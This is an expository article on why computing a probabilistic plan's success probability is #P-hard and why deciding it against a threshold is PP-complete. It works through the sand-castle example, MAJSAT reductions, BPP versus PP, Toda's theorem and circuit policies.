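# The complexity of computing a plan's probability of success

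## Plans with uncertain outcomes, and the classes #P and PP

In artificial intelligence, planning is the problem of choosing actions that lead from a known starting situation to a goal. The oldest work on it assumes that every action has exactly one result. In probabilistic planning, an action can have several possible results, each with a known probability, so a plan reaches its goal only with some probability, called its success probability. The reviewer, meaning the person or program that has to approve a finished plan, will want to know this probability, or at least whether it lies above some required level.

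The difficulty of computing a plan's probability of success depends a good deal on the form of the model. If the model lists every state of the world, the computation is routine arithmetic. Large models usually describe the world by variables and rules instead, because even a hundred yes/no variables give 2^100 possible states, too many to list. For these compact models, the computation is hard in the precise sense used in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved the two central results in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998). Deciding whether a given plan's success probability exceeds a threshold is complete for a class of problems called PP, and deciding whether there is a small plan whose probability exceeds the threshold is complete for NP^PP, which is probably a larger class. Computing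 the probability itself is at least as hard as any counting problem in the class #P.

Understanding these statements requires the planning model first, then the complexity classes. We assume throughout that the model is given and correct. If its probabilities are wrong, the success probability computed from them will be wrong too, and results about computational complexity can't correct it.

### States, actions and plans

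A probabilistic planning model consists of a finite set S of states, a start state s₀, a finite set A of actions, a transition function t and a set G of goal states. The value t(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. For any fixed s and a, these values add up to 1 over all s′. The next state depends only on the present state and the action.

The simplest kind of plan is a fixed sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₕ, to be followed in order whatever happens. The number of steps h is the horizon. Once the plan is fixed, chance decides the rest. A run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₕ with probability

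t(s₀, a₁, s₁) · t(s₁, a₂, s₂) · … · t(sₕ₋₁, aₕ, sₕ),

and the success probability is the sum of these products over all runs whose last state sₕ lies in G.

The number of runs can grow exponentially with the horizon, but computing the probability of success doesn't require enumerating them. An algorithm can instead store the probability of being in each state after k steps and update these probabilities once per action. After action a, the new probability of s′ is the sum, over all states s, of the old probability of s times t(s, a, s′). With N states, each update takes about N² multiplications, so the whole plan takes about hN².

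Two yes/no problems recur below. Plan evaluation is the problem of deciding whether a given plan's success probability in a given model exceeds a given threshold θ. Plan existence is the problem of deciding whether any plan within a given size bound has a success probability above θ. Littman and colleagues cap that bound at the size of the model's description. Without some such limit, the only plans above the threshold might be exponentially long, and knowing that they exist would not be useful.

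### Explicit and compact models

An explicit model, called "flat" in the planning papers, lists its N states and gives an N × N matrix of transition probabilities for each action. A compact model, usually called "propositional", "factored" or "succinct", describes a state by the truth values of n Boolean variables, so n variables represent 2^n states.

A planning domain might have ten coins and one action, which tosses them all. The explicit model has 2^10 = 1,024 states, one for each pattern of heads and tails, and one matrix with 1,048,576 entries, all equal to 1/1,024. The compact model has ten variables and ten one-line rules, each giving one coin a probability of 1/2 of showing heads after the toss. With a hundred coins, the compact model would have a hundred rules, while the explicit model's matrix would have 2^200 entries.

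Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input. The step-by-step method above takes time hN², which is polynomial for an explicit model because the input already contains the N × N matrices. For a compact model, N is 2^n, so the same method takes time h · 4^n on an input that may be only a few pages long. This does not by itself prove the problem hard, because there might be a faster method. With ten independent coins, for example, the probability that all show heads is (1/2)^10, which can be computed without listing the states. This shortcut fails when the variables influence one another.

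Littman and colleagues write the rules of a compact model as decision trees, with one tree for each action and variable. Each inner node tests a variable and branches on the result, and each leaf holds the probability that the tree's own variable is true after the action. The trees for an action have a fixed order, and a tree may test the old value of any variable and the new value of any variable whose tree comes earlier. To find t(s, a, s′), one follows each of the n trees for a to a leaf, takes the leaf's number ρ if the tree's variable is true in s′ and 1 − ρ if it is false, and multiplies these n factors. The goal is also represented compactly, as a set of variables, and every state in which all of them are true is a goal state.

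Besides decision trees, actions can be described with two-stage temporal Bayes networks, which show how each variable after an action depends on variables before it, or with probabilistic state-space operators, which list an action's possible effects under each condition. Littman showed in earlier work that a program can translate any of these notations into the others in polynomial time, so the complexity results do not depend on the choice of notation. The results do require each probability to have at most polynomially many digits.

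Two operations stay fast in a compact model, however many states it has. Given a state and an action, a program can draw a random next state with the right probabilities by going through the trees in order and tossing a weighted coin at each leaf it reaches. Given two states, it can compute the probability of the transition between them by the product rule just described. But it has no evident quick way to add up the probabilities of exponentially many runs.

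### The sand castle

The example that Littman and colleagues use to illustrate all this is small enough to work by hand. Somebody on a beach wants to build a sand castle, and a moat would help to protect it from the waves. There are two variables, moat and castle, and hence four states. Both variables are false at the start, and the goal is that castle be true. There are two actions, dig and erect, with these rules:

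| Action | Variable | Situation | Probability that the variable is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| dig | moat | moat already there | 1 |
| dig | moat | no moat | 1/2 |
| dig | castle | any | unchanged |
| erect | castle | castle already there | 1 |
| erect | castle | no castle, moat there | 1/2 |
| erect | castle | no castle, no moat | 1/4 |
| erect | moat | no moat | 0 |
| erect | moat | moat there, castle already there | 3/4 |
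| erect | moat | moat there, castle has just gone up | 1 |
| erect | moat | moat there, attempt at the castle failed | 1/2 |

The last two rows show why a tree may have to test a new value. Suppose there is a moat and no castle, and the builder tries to erect one. The castle goes up with probability 1/2, in which case the moat certainly survives. If the attempt fails, the moat is equally likely to survive or collapse, so each of these outcomes has probability 1/4. A castle without a moat is impossible. If the moat's tree could test only old values, the two variables would have to change independently. The moat would still survive with probability 3/4 overall, but a castle without a moat would have probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

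In the plan dig, dig, erect, there is a moat with probability 1/2 after the first dig and 3/4 after the second. The erect step then succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, or 0.4375.

Longer plans need a little more bookkeeping, because a failed attempt can destroy the moat. Once the castle stands, neither action removes it, so the two states with a castle can share a column. For the plan dig, dig, dig, erect, erect the probabilities develop as follows:

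| After | Neither | Moat only | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dig | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| dig | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| dig | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0 |
| erect | 10/32 | 7/32 | 15/32 |
| erect | 37/128 | 7/128 | 84/128 |

The success probability is 84/128 = 0.65625. The entry 10/32 in the fifth row is the sum of 7/8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/32, for a failed attempt in which the moat collapses, and 1/8 × 3/4 = 3/32, for a failed attempt that started without a moat.

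The same five actions in the order dig, dig, erect, dig, erect do slightly better:

| After | Neither | Moat only | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dig | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| dig | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| erect | 6/16 | 3/16 | 7/16 |
| dig | 3/16 | 6/16 | 7/16 |
| erect | 15/64 | 6/64 | 43/64 |

Here the success probability is 43/64 = 0.671875. The first attempt at the castle is slightly less likely to succeed than before (14/32 against 15/32), but the third dig now comes when the moat is more likely to be missing, and it repairs some of the damage from a failed attempt. The gain outweighs the loss by 1/64. With a threshold of 0.66, the answer to the plan-evaluation question is no for the previous order and yes for this one, so the answer to the plan-existence question with a bound of five steps is yes.

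A plan may also react to what happens. One that digs until a moat appears, up to three times, and then tries once to erect the castle succeeds with probability 7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 0.46875. It is more likely to succeed than dig, dig, erect, and it digs less, 1.75 times on average. A plan that loops until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1. Littman and colleagues also consider plans that leave the order of some steps open. One of these allows only the two five-step sequences above, so its success probability must be defined by convention, as that of the best order (0.671875), that of the worst (0.65625), or the average (about 0.661). The average is closer to the worst because four of the six ways of ordering the individual steps give the weaker sequence.

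### Success as a count of coin tosses

The probability of 7/16 for dig, dig, erect can also be found by counting. Let one fair coin decide each dig, and let two more decide the attempt to erect the castle. If there is a moat, the attempt succeeds when the first of these two coins shows heads; if there is no moat, both must show heads. The four coins have 16 equally likely outcomes. At least one dig works in 12 of them, and the castle is built in 6 of those 12. In the other 4 there is no moat, and the castle is built in 1 of them. The plan therefore succeeds in 7 of the 16 outcomes.

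The same method works for any compact model whose probabilities are multiples of 1/2^b. Each step sets n variables and each variable takes at most b coin tosses, so a plan with horizon h uses at most nhb tosses. The success probability is the number of toss sequences that end in a goal state, divided by the total number of sequences. With 20 variables, 10 steps and b = 2, there are 400 tosses. A computer can quickly follow any one sequence through the model, but there are 2^400 sequences, or about 10^120. The classes #P and PP describe problems of this kind, in which each case is easy to check and the question is about the number of cases.

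### P, NP, reductions and oracles

P is the class of yes/no problems that some program decides in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a given Boolean formula true. Such an assignment is the short proof. The formula is usually in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or their negations.

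A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation of inputs for X into inputs for Y that preserves the answer, so a fast program for Y yields a fast program for X. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. SAT is complete for NP. An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves any case of some problem in one step. P^C is the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can decide with an oracle for a problem in C, and NP^C is the class of problems whose short proofs such a program can check.

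Another description of NP carries over directly to counting. A nondeterministic machine is a program that may, at certain points, continue in either of two ways, so it can have many possible paths on one input, each ending in acceptance or rejection. A problem is in NP if some nondeterministic polynomial-time machine has at least one accepting path exactly when the answer is yes. For SAT, the machine branches once for each variable, setting it to true or false, and accepts if the resulting assignment satisfies the formula.

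### The counting class #P

Leslie Valiant introduced #P (pronounced "sharp P") in 1979. A function f belongs to #P if there is a nondeterministic polynomial-time machine such that, for every input x, f(x) is the number of the machine's accepting paths on x. Equivalently, f counts the short proofs that a polynomial-time checker would accept. The basic example is counting the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula, which is complete for the class. Functions in #P have whole numbers as values, so the class cannot be compared directly with P and NP, which contain yes/no problems. Researchers call computing a success probability #P-hard rather than #P-complete, on the technicality that the probability is a fraction.

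A counting problem is at least as hard as the corresponding existence problem, because the number of solutions shows whether any exist. Counting can also be much harder. Valiant's article was about the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum, over all ways of choosing one entry from each row and each column, of the product of the chosen entries. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half of the terms, and Gaussian elimination computes it in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the permanent, and Valiant proved that computing it is #P-complete even for matrices of zeros and ones.

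If such a matrix records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job that they can do. Finding one such allocation, or finding that there is none, takes polynomial time, but counting them all is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula.

### The majority class PP, and MAJSAT

John Gill defined PP, for "probabilistic polynomial time", in 1977. A yes/no problem is in PP if some nondeterministic polynomial-time machine accepts on more than half of its paths exactly when the answer is yes. All paths here make the same number of two-way choices, so choosing by fair coin flips would make them equally likely. Deciding a PP problem therefore requires knowing only whether the count in #P is more than half the total number of paths. For dig, dig, erect and a threshold of 1/2, the answer is no, because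 the count is 7 and half the total is 8.

The standard complete problem for PP is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments to a CNF formula satisfy it. For example, the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) has eight assignments. If x₁ is true, then x₃ must be true and x₂ is free, which gives two satisfying assignments. If x₁ is false, then x₂ must be true and x₃ is free, which gives two more. Exactly half of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the answer to MAJSAT is no, even though the answer to SAT is yes.

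Littman and colleagues credit the PP-completeness of MAJSAT to results by Gill and Janos Simon combined. The idea is the same one that makes SAT NP-complete. A formula can describe a machine's whole computation, and it can be built so that each accepting path corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment. Because the formula has extra variables for the intermediate steps, half of the paths no longer corresponds to half of the assignments, so padding is added to move the threshold back to one half. MAJSAT allows clauses of any length. Plan evaluation in compact models is also PP-complete, and the proof builds a planning model around a MAJSAT formula.

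PP contains NP. To see this, take a formula with n variables and s satisfying assignments. A machine picks an assignment by n two-way choices and then makes one more two-way choice. It accepts on both final branches if the assignment satisfies the formula, and on only one of them otherwise. Of the 2^(n+1) paths, 2s + (2^n − s) = 2^n + s accept, which is more than half exactly when s is at least 1, meaning the formula is satisfiable. PP also contains coNP, because swapping acceptance and rejection, with an adjustment for exact ties, turns a PP machine for a problem into one for its complement.

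### BPP, and why a majority can escape sampling

For some problems in PP, we can reliably tell whether most paths accept by following a sample of random paths and counting how many do. These problems form the class BPP, for "bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time". A problem is in BPP if some machine accepts on at least two thirds of its paths when the answer is yes and on at most one third when the answer is no. Because the proportion never falls in between, a majority vote over some 250 independent random runs gives the wrong answer less than once in a million times, however large the input is.

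PP requires no gap between the acceptance probabilities of yes and no instances. Given a formula with 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the machine used to show that NP is contained in PP has 2^51 paths, of which 2^50 + 1 accept. Without that assignment, exactly 2^50 would accept, and the correct answer would be no. The answer therefore depends on one assignment out of about 10^15. Detecting the difference by sampling would take more than 10^30 runs, far more than checking every path once. In general, the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 1/2^n requires a number of runs proportional to 4^n.

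Simulation can therefore quickly show whether a plan's success probability is above or below the threshold when the two are far apart, but it may fail to do so when they are close. The definition of plan evaluation does not require a gap between them, and a reviewer who has only the plan and the model generally cannot tell beforehand which case applies.

Complexity theorists also express the distance between BPP and PP using the polynomial hierarchy, PH, a family of classes that starts with NP and coNP and goes on to questions with more alternations of "there is" and "for all". One second-level question is whether there is a move in some short game to which every reply loses. Clemens Lautemann proved that all of BPP lies in the second level. Lance Fortnow gives the formula behind the proof in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Repeating the computation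 first makes the error tiny. The answer is then yes exactly when there is a short list of bit patterns z₁, …, zₘ such that, for every string y of coin tosses, the machine accepts on at least one of the strings made by flipping y's bits according to a pattern in the list. A few well-chosen patterns are enough to cover every y if the machine accepts on nearly all toss strings, but no short list can do so if it accepts on almost none.

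### Toda's theorem and the chain of classes

Seinosuke Toda proved in a 1991 article, which later won the Gödel Prize, that P^PP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy (PH). This means that a polynomial-time program with an oracle for majority questions can decide every problem in PH. If PP lay on some fixed level of the hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse to a finite number of levels, which most researchers consider unlikely.

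The first stage of the proof uses random choices to turn any question in PH into the question of whether a certain number of accepting paths is odd, with a small probability of error. The second stage removes the error with a single exact count that covers all the random choices at once. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow observed that a new pseudorandom generator, together with older work by Ken Regan and Jim Royer, gives another proof of the first stage.

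Since the second stage requires a count, the theorem also places PH inside P^#P. In fact P^#P and P^PP are the same class. A PP oracle is enough to compute a count by binary search. Suppose a machine makes m two-way choices and s of its 2^m paths accept. To test whether s is greater than some number k, add one two-way choice at the beginning. One branch leads into the original machine, and the other leads to 2^m further paths, of which exactly 2^m − k accept. Then s + 2^m − k of the 2^(m+1) paths accept, which is more than half exactly when s is greater than k. Each comparison therefore takes one question to the PP oracle, and m + 1 comparisons, each halving the remaining range, determine s. Conversely, a machine that can compute s can answer a PP question by checking whether s is more than half of 2^m.

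Deciding whether a plan's probability of success meets a given threshold is as hard as computing the probability exactly, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. If a program could quickly answer the yes/no question for every compact model, plan and threshold, a few hundred or a few thousand calls to it would yield the exact probability.

One more class completes the picture. NP^PP contains the problems that a program could solve by guessing a short answer and checking it with a PP oracle. Plan existence has this form, since one can guess a plan and then evaluate it. The complete problem that Littman and colleagues devised for this class, E-MAJSAT, puts a "there is" in front of MAJSAT. The classes then line up as follows, where ⊆ means that everything in the class on the left is also in the class on the right:

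P ⊆ NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains PP because a program can go through all the paths one at a time, reusing the same memory for each and keeping only a running count. A count up to 2^m fits in m + 1 bits. PSPACE also contains NP^PP because a program can go through all the guesses in the same way.

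Nobody has proved that any of these inclusions is strict. P could equal PSPACE, in which case every problem in the chain, including plan evaluation and plan existence, would have a polynomial-time algorithm, but hardly anyone believes this. Because plan evaluation is PP-complete, it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals PP. If P did equal PP, it would also equal NP and, by Toda's theorem, contain the whole polynomial hierarchy. Littman and colleagues note that P is provably smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE. At least one of the inclusions between P and EXP is therefore strict, but nobody knows which.

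The results that AI systems produced in 2026 have not changed what is known about the chain. The closest was a computer-checked proof, released by Anthropic in November, that no polynomial-size circuit built from additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. But computing with bits might be more powerful than computing with sums and products alone, and Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result does not separate the traditional classes and that it remains open whether #P functions are computable in polynomial time. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a method for counting the satisfying assignments of formulas with clauses of bounded length in less than exponential time, but Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) makes clear that this is still very far from polynomial.

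There has also been some progress at the wide end of the chain, on separating P from PSPACE. Aaronson (2025), in *Ryan Williams strikes again*, reported a theorem by Ryan Williams that any computation of t steps can be done with memory close to the square root of t. If the argument could be applied repeatedly to its own result, it would prove P ≠ PSPACE, but so far it cannot. Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that he believes P and NP are different but does not expect to live to see a proof, whether by a person or a machine. One reader replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months, and that such confidence is hard to justify.

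## Why evaluating a fixed plan is PP-complete

Littman and colleagues proved that plan evaluation in compact models is PP-complete, both for fixed sequences of actions and for loop-free plans that branch on what has happened. They showed that the problem is PP-hard by translating any MAJSAT question into a question about a plan. They showed that it is in PP by constructing a nondeterministic machine that accepts on more than half of its paths exactly when the plan's success probability exceeds the threshold.

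### A one-step plan that tests a formula

The reduction turns a CNF formula with n variables and m clauses into a planning model with n + m + 2 Boolean variables, all initially false. These are x₁ to xₙ for the formula's variables, clause₁ to clauseₘ for its clauses, and two more, satisfied and done. The goal is to make satisfied true. The only action is evaluate, and the plan is to execute it once.

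The action uses the rule that a decision tree may test the new values of variables whose trees come earlier. Each of the first n trees is a single leaf holding 1/2, so together they generate a random assignment. The tree for each clause variable then makes that variable true if any literal in the clause is true. The tree for the variable satisfied tests whether all the clause variables are now true. The variable done records that evaluate has run, so that a second execution cannot try another assignment. The plan here has only one step and does not need done, but Littman and colleagues use the same model again for plan existence.

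For the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃), the model has seven variables and the action has these rules:

| Variable | Value after evaluate |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | each true with probability 1/2 |
| clause₁ | true if the new x₁ is true or the new x₂ is false |
| clause₂ | true if the new x₁ is false or the new x₃ is true |
| satisfied | true if the new clause₁ and the new clause₂ are both true |
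| done | true |

The model has 2^7 = 128 states, but evaluate can lead to only eight of them, one for each assignment. Each has probability 1/8:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | clause₁ | clause₂ | satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
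| false | true | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the plan succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. The answer is therefore no both to whether more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula and to whether the plan succeeds with probability greater than 1/2.

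Only the n coin tosses are random, and they determine everything that follows. The success probability is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, and it exceeds 1/2 exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. The decision trees have about as many nodes as the formula has literals, so a program can write down the model in polynomial time. Every problem in PP reduces to MAJSAT, and hence to plan evaluation. The construction also shows that computing the success probability is #P-hard, because multiplying it by 2^n gives the number of satisfying assignments.

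*The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk, 2013), a 1997 conference paper, contains an earlier version of the proof. The plan in that version has two steps. The first leads from the start state to a random assignment, and the second leads to an accepting state if the assignment satisfies the formula and to a rejecting state otherwise. The decision problem in that paper is whether the success probability is at least θ, so for the formula above, with θ = 1/2, the answer would be yes.

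### Spreading the formula over many small actions

One could reasonably object that evaluate is unrealistic as an action, because it tosses n coins and evaluates an entire formula in one step. Nobody would expect to find such an action in a model of a factory or a rescue mission. If the hardness depended on it, a reviewer could avoid the hardness by insisting on simple actions.

The same computation also works with very simple actions in a longer plan. For each variable of the formula, one action tosses a coin to set that variable and changes nothing else. For each literal in each clause, one action makes the clause variable true if the literal is true and otherwise leaves it alone. Finally, one action sets each of the variables pass₁ to passₘ in turn. The first makes pass₁ true if clause₁ is true, and each later one makes passⱼ true if passⱼ₋₁ and clauseⱼ are both true. The goal is that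 passₘ be true. For the example formula, the plan has nine steps: three for the coin tosses, four for the literals and two for the pass variables.

Each of these actions changes one variable and depends on at most two, and only the tosses involve chance. The plan succeeds with probability equal to the fraction of satisfying assignments, so evaluation is PP-hard even when every action is this simple. The difficulty comes from how the steps combine, because a variable such as x₁ may appear in many clauses, and the outcomes of those clauses are then not independent.

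Formulas of this kind also arise in plans that weren't designed to encode them. Suppose an organiser invites n helpers to an event, each of whom attends with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Each task needs at least one of two particular helpers, a helper can take on several tasks, and the event succeeds if every task is covered. The success probability is the fraction of assignments that satisfy a CNF formula with two variables per clause and no negations. Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the satisfying assignments is #P-complete even for formulas this restricted, so computing the organiser's exact probability is #P-hard. With clauses this short, the difficulty of the yes/no question depends on the threshold.

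Despite the theorem, plans are still easy to evaluate in some compact models, including many whose variables influence one another only weakly. But a reviewer who wants to rely on a faster method has to know that the model has this property or a similar one.

### Giving each run its share of paths

The other half of the proof needs a machine whose paths represent the runs of the plan in proportion to their probabilities. Its two-way choices replace the coin tosses in the earlier count of successes. Suppose first that every leaf of every decision tree holds a multiple of 1/2^b. The machine goes through each action's n trees in order, makes b two-way choices at the leaf it reaches in each, and reads them as a binary number r between 0 and 2^b − 1. If the leaf holds ρ, the machine makes the variable true when r is less than ρ · 2^b, which holds for exactly ρ · 2^b of the 2^b possible values.

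The machine makes nb binary choices for each action. The number of ways these choices can lead from state s to state s′ is a product of n counts, one for each variable, and equals 2^(nb) · t(s, a, s′). Over h actions, a run with probability q therefore accounts for q · 2^(nbh) of the 2^(nbh) computation paths. If the machine accepts in goal states and the plan succeeds with probability p, exactly p · 2^(nbh) paths accept. Each path takes polynomial time because n, b and h are at most polynomial in the input length.

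Littman and colleagues describe these paths as a tree in which a node for state s has ν · 2^b children for each next state of probability ν. They define b as a bound on the number of digits in the leaf values. This bound is too small, because a transition probability is a product of n leaf values and can have n times as many digits. For example, the leaves of their action evaluate hold only 0, 1/2 and 1, so b would be 1. But each possible next state in the example above has probability 1/8, so the formula would give it 1/8 · 2 = 1/4 children. Replacing b with nb makes every number of children whole, and the theorem still holds because nb is polynomial.

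For plans with branches, the machine also keeps track of its place in the plan. After each action, it follows the branch whose condition the new state meets. Some runs end sooner than others, and a short run would have too few paths if the machine stopped there. The machine therefore keeps making choices, without using them, until all paths are equally long. For example, the sand-castle plan digs until there is a moat, at most three times, and then tries once to erect the castle. One coin toss for each possible dig and two for the castle give 32 possible sequences. If the first dig works, the next two tosses have no effect, but sequences that differ only in those tosses still count separately. Of the 32 sequences, 15 succeed, which matches the plan's success probability of 0.46875.

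Probabilities such as 1/3 are not multiples of any 1/2^b. Littman and colleagues assume binary fractions and warn that rounding other numbers to this form could introduce errors, which would matter if the success probability were very close to the threshold. A small change to the machine makes rounding unnecessary. Let D be a common denominator of all the numbers in the leaves. At each leaf, the machine chooses a binary number with enough bits to represent 0 to D − 1, and it rejects if the number is D or more. The number of accepting paths is then p · D^(nh), and the question is whether this exceeds θ · D^(nh).

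### Moving the threshold to one half

A PP machine accepts an input when more than half of its paths accept, but a reviewer may want a success probability above a different threshold θ, such as 0.66 or 0.999. The proof therefore adds dummy paths, as in the earlier argument that a PP oracle can compute a count. For a machine with N paths of equal length, it adds N more, of which N − k accept, where k is θN rounded down. More than half of the 2N paths then accept exactly when more than k of the original ones do. Since the number of accepting original paths is an integer, it exceeds k exactly when it exceeds θN.

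The two five-step plans for the sand castle illustrate this with θ = 0.66. Each plan needs seven coin tosses, one for each of the three digs and two for each of the two attempts at the castle, so N is 128. The better order succeeds in 86 of the 128 toss sequences and the worse one in 84. Since θN is 84.48, k is 84 and 44 of the additional paths accept. The better order then has 86 + 44 = 130 accepting paths out of 256, which is more than half, so the answer is yes. The worse order has 128, exactly half, so the answer is no.

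The same idea works inside a planning model. Suppose a plan succeeds with probability p, and we add a fair coin toss at the start. On heads the plan continues as before, and on tails it succeeds with probability 1 − θ. The new plan's success probability is p/2 + (1 − θ)/2, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when p exceeds θ. A program that can determine whether the success probability exceeds 1/2 in any compact model can therefore be used to determine whether it exceeds any given θ.

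### Recovering the exact probability

For a given model and plan, p · 2^(nbh) is the number of accepting paths of a polynomial-time machine, so the function that computes it is in #P. We can therefore find p exactly with the binary search described earlier for PP oracles, using threshold questions about the plan itself.

For the better sand-castle plan, seven coins are enough, so p must be one of the 129 fractions 0/128, 1/128, …, 128/128. Seven threshold questions identify it:

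| Is the success probability above … | Answer | Possible numbers of successful toss sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 64/128 | yes | 65 to 128 |
| 96/128 | no | 65 to 96 |
| 80/128 | yes | 81 to 96 |
| 88/128 | no | 81 to 88 |
| 84/128 | yes | 85 to 88 |
| 86/128 | no | 85 or 86 |
| 85/128 | yes | 86 |

The success probability is 86/128, or 43/64. With the general bound of nb = 4 tosses per step, the search would begin with 2^20 + 1 possible values and take up to 21 questions. Its thresholds may be within one unit in the last binary digit of p, so a program that answered correctly only when p was far from θ would not be enough.

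PP-completeness also makes it unlikely that every plan above the threshold has a short proof of its being so that a reviewer could check in polynomial time. If every such plan had one, plan evaluation would be in NP, and so would every other problem in PP, including all of coNP. NP would then equal coNP, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. For some models, there may still well be a convincing short argument that a plan is good enough.

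### Policies written as circuits

A plan can also be a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on the current state or the whole history. Listing an action for each of the 2^n states would take too much space, but a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, can often represent the rule compactly. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) studies such policies in Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have the same states and actions as the planning models here but give every state a numerical reward instead of marking some as goals. Circuits also describe the transition probabilities and rewards. The problem is to decide whether the policy's expected total reward over T steps exceeds a number k, where T is at most polynomial.

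Liberatore showed that this question is in PP. The probability of a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_d is the product of its d transition probabilities, where the policy circuit supplies the action at each step. The sequence contributes this product times the reward of s_d, and the expected total reward is the reward of s₀ plus the contributions of all sequences of one to T steps. This sum has exponentially many terms, but a program can compute each one in polynomial time. Deciding whether such a sum exceeds a given number is another standard way to describe PP.

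The problem is also PP-hard. Liberatore's proof uses one action for each variable of a formula. The i-th action adds either xᵢ or its negation to the state, with equal probability, and the policy carries out the actions in order. The reward is 1 for a complete assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other state, so the expected reward is the fraction of satisfying assignments. This is a further answer to the objection about artificial actions, because the formula is in the reward function and each action is a single coin toss. Liberatore notes that the same argument shows that computing the expected reward is #P-hard.

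Littman and colleagues showed that evaluation is also PP-complete for compact plans in which variables encode the names of the plan's steps and decision trees determine which step comes next. Such a plan can have exponentially many steps, but each run may pass through only polynomially many of them. Evaluation stays PP-complete even if the plan tosses coins of its own, which add to the number of choices on each path.

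Evaluation remains in PP when transitions are given by circuits, although simulation may become difficult. Decision trees let a program draw a random next state by tossing one weighted coin per variable, but a circuit that only computes t(s, a, s′) for two given states need not offer any such method. For example, an action might lead with certainty to the one state that encodes the two prime factors of a given number, smaller first. A small circuit can check any proposed state by multiplying the two numbers and testing whether they are prime, but finding the next state means factoring the number. The PP machine avoids this by guessing a next state and then continuing on a number of paths proportional to that state's probability, which is zero for a wrong guess. Goldsmith and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time way to turn such circuits into the other compact notations. A PP machine can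 carry out the conversion, though, so the choice of notation does not affect completeness for PP or the larger classes.

### Hidden states and discounted rewards

In many problems, the person or robot carrying out a plan cannot see the full state of the world. This makes choosing a good plan harder but doesn't change the complexity of evaluating one. The actions in a fixed sequence don't depend on the state, and those in a branching plan depend only on the conditions written on its branches. The machine that evaluates the plan can keep the full state in memory even if the robot can't see it. Littman and colleagues point out that their proofs don't depend on observability.

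Planning problems often discount rewards, so that a reward t steps from now counts only γ^t times as much, for some γ between 0 and 1. One can turn these problems into questions about success probabilities too, by shifting and scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and making the process stop with probability 1 − γ at every step. When it stops, it succeeds with probability equal to the scaled reward at that step. The process is still running after t steps with probability γ^t, so its success probability is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted sum of the scaled rewards.

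Littman and colleagues sketch this translation, citing earlier work by Anne Condon, but the formula they print gives too much weight to late rewards because it has no outcome for stopping without success. For example, if the scaled reward is 0 at the first step and 1 at every step after that, forever, the success probability should be γ, but the printed formula gives 1. Adding a failure state fixes the error. For plans with a polynomial horizon, the corrected translation again leads to a problem in PP.

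The polynomial horizon matters in all these results. A number of steps written in binary can be exponential in the number of digits, since a hundred digits can express about 2^100 steps. A machine would then need exponential time to follow a single path, and the argument for membership in PP would fail. Liberatore therefore writes the horizon in unary, where T takes T symbols.

### Explicit models

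The proof of PP-hardness fails for explicit models because the translation from MAJSAT would produce matrices too large for any polynomial-time program to write down. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, for example, would lead to a model with 2^502 states. Littman and colleagues proved that plan evaluation in explicit models is complete for a much smaller class, PL (probabilistic logspace). PL is defined like PP, by a majority of accepting paths, but its machines may use only memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in PL is also in P, and parallel computers can solve these problems very quickly.

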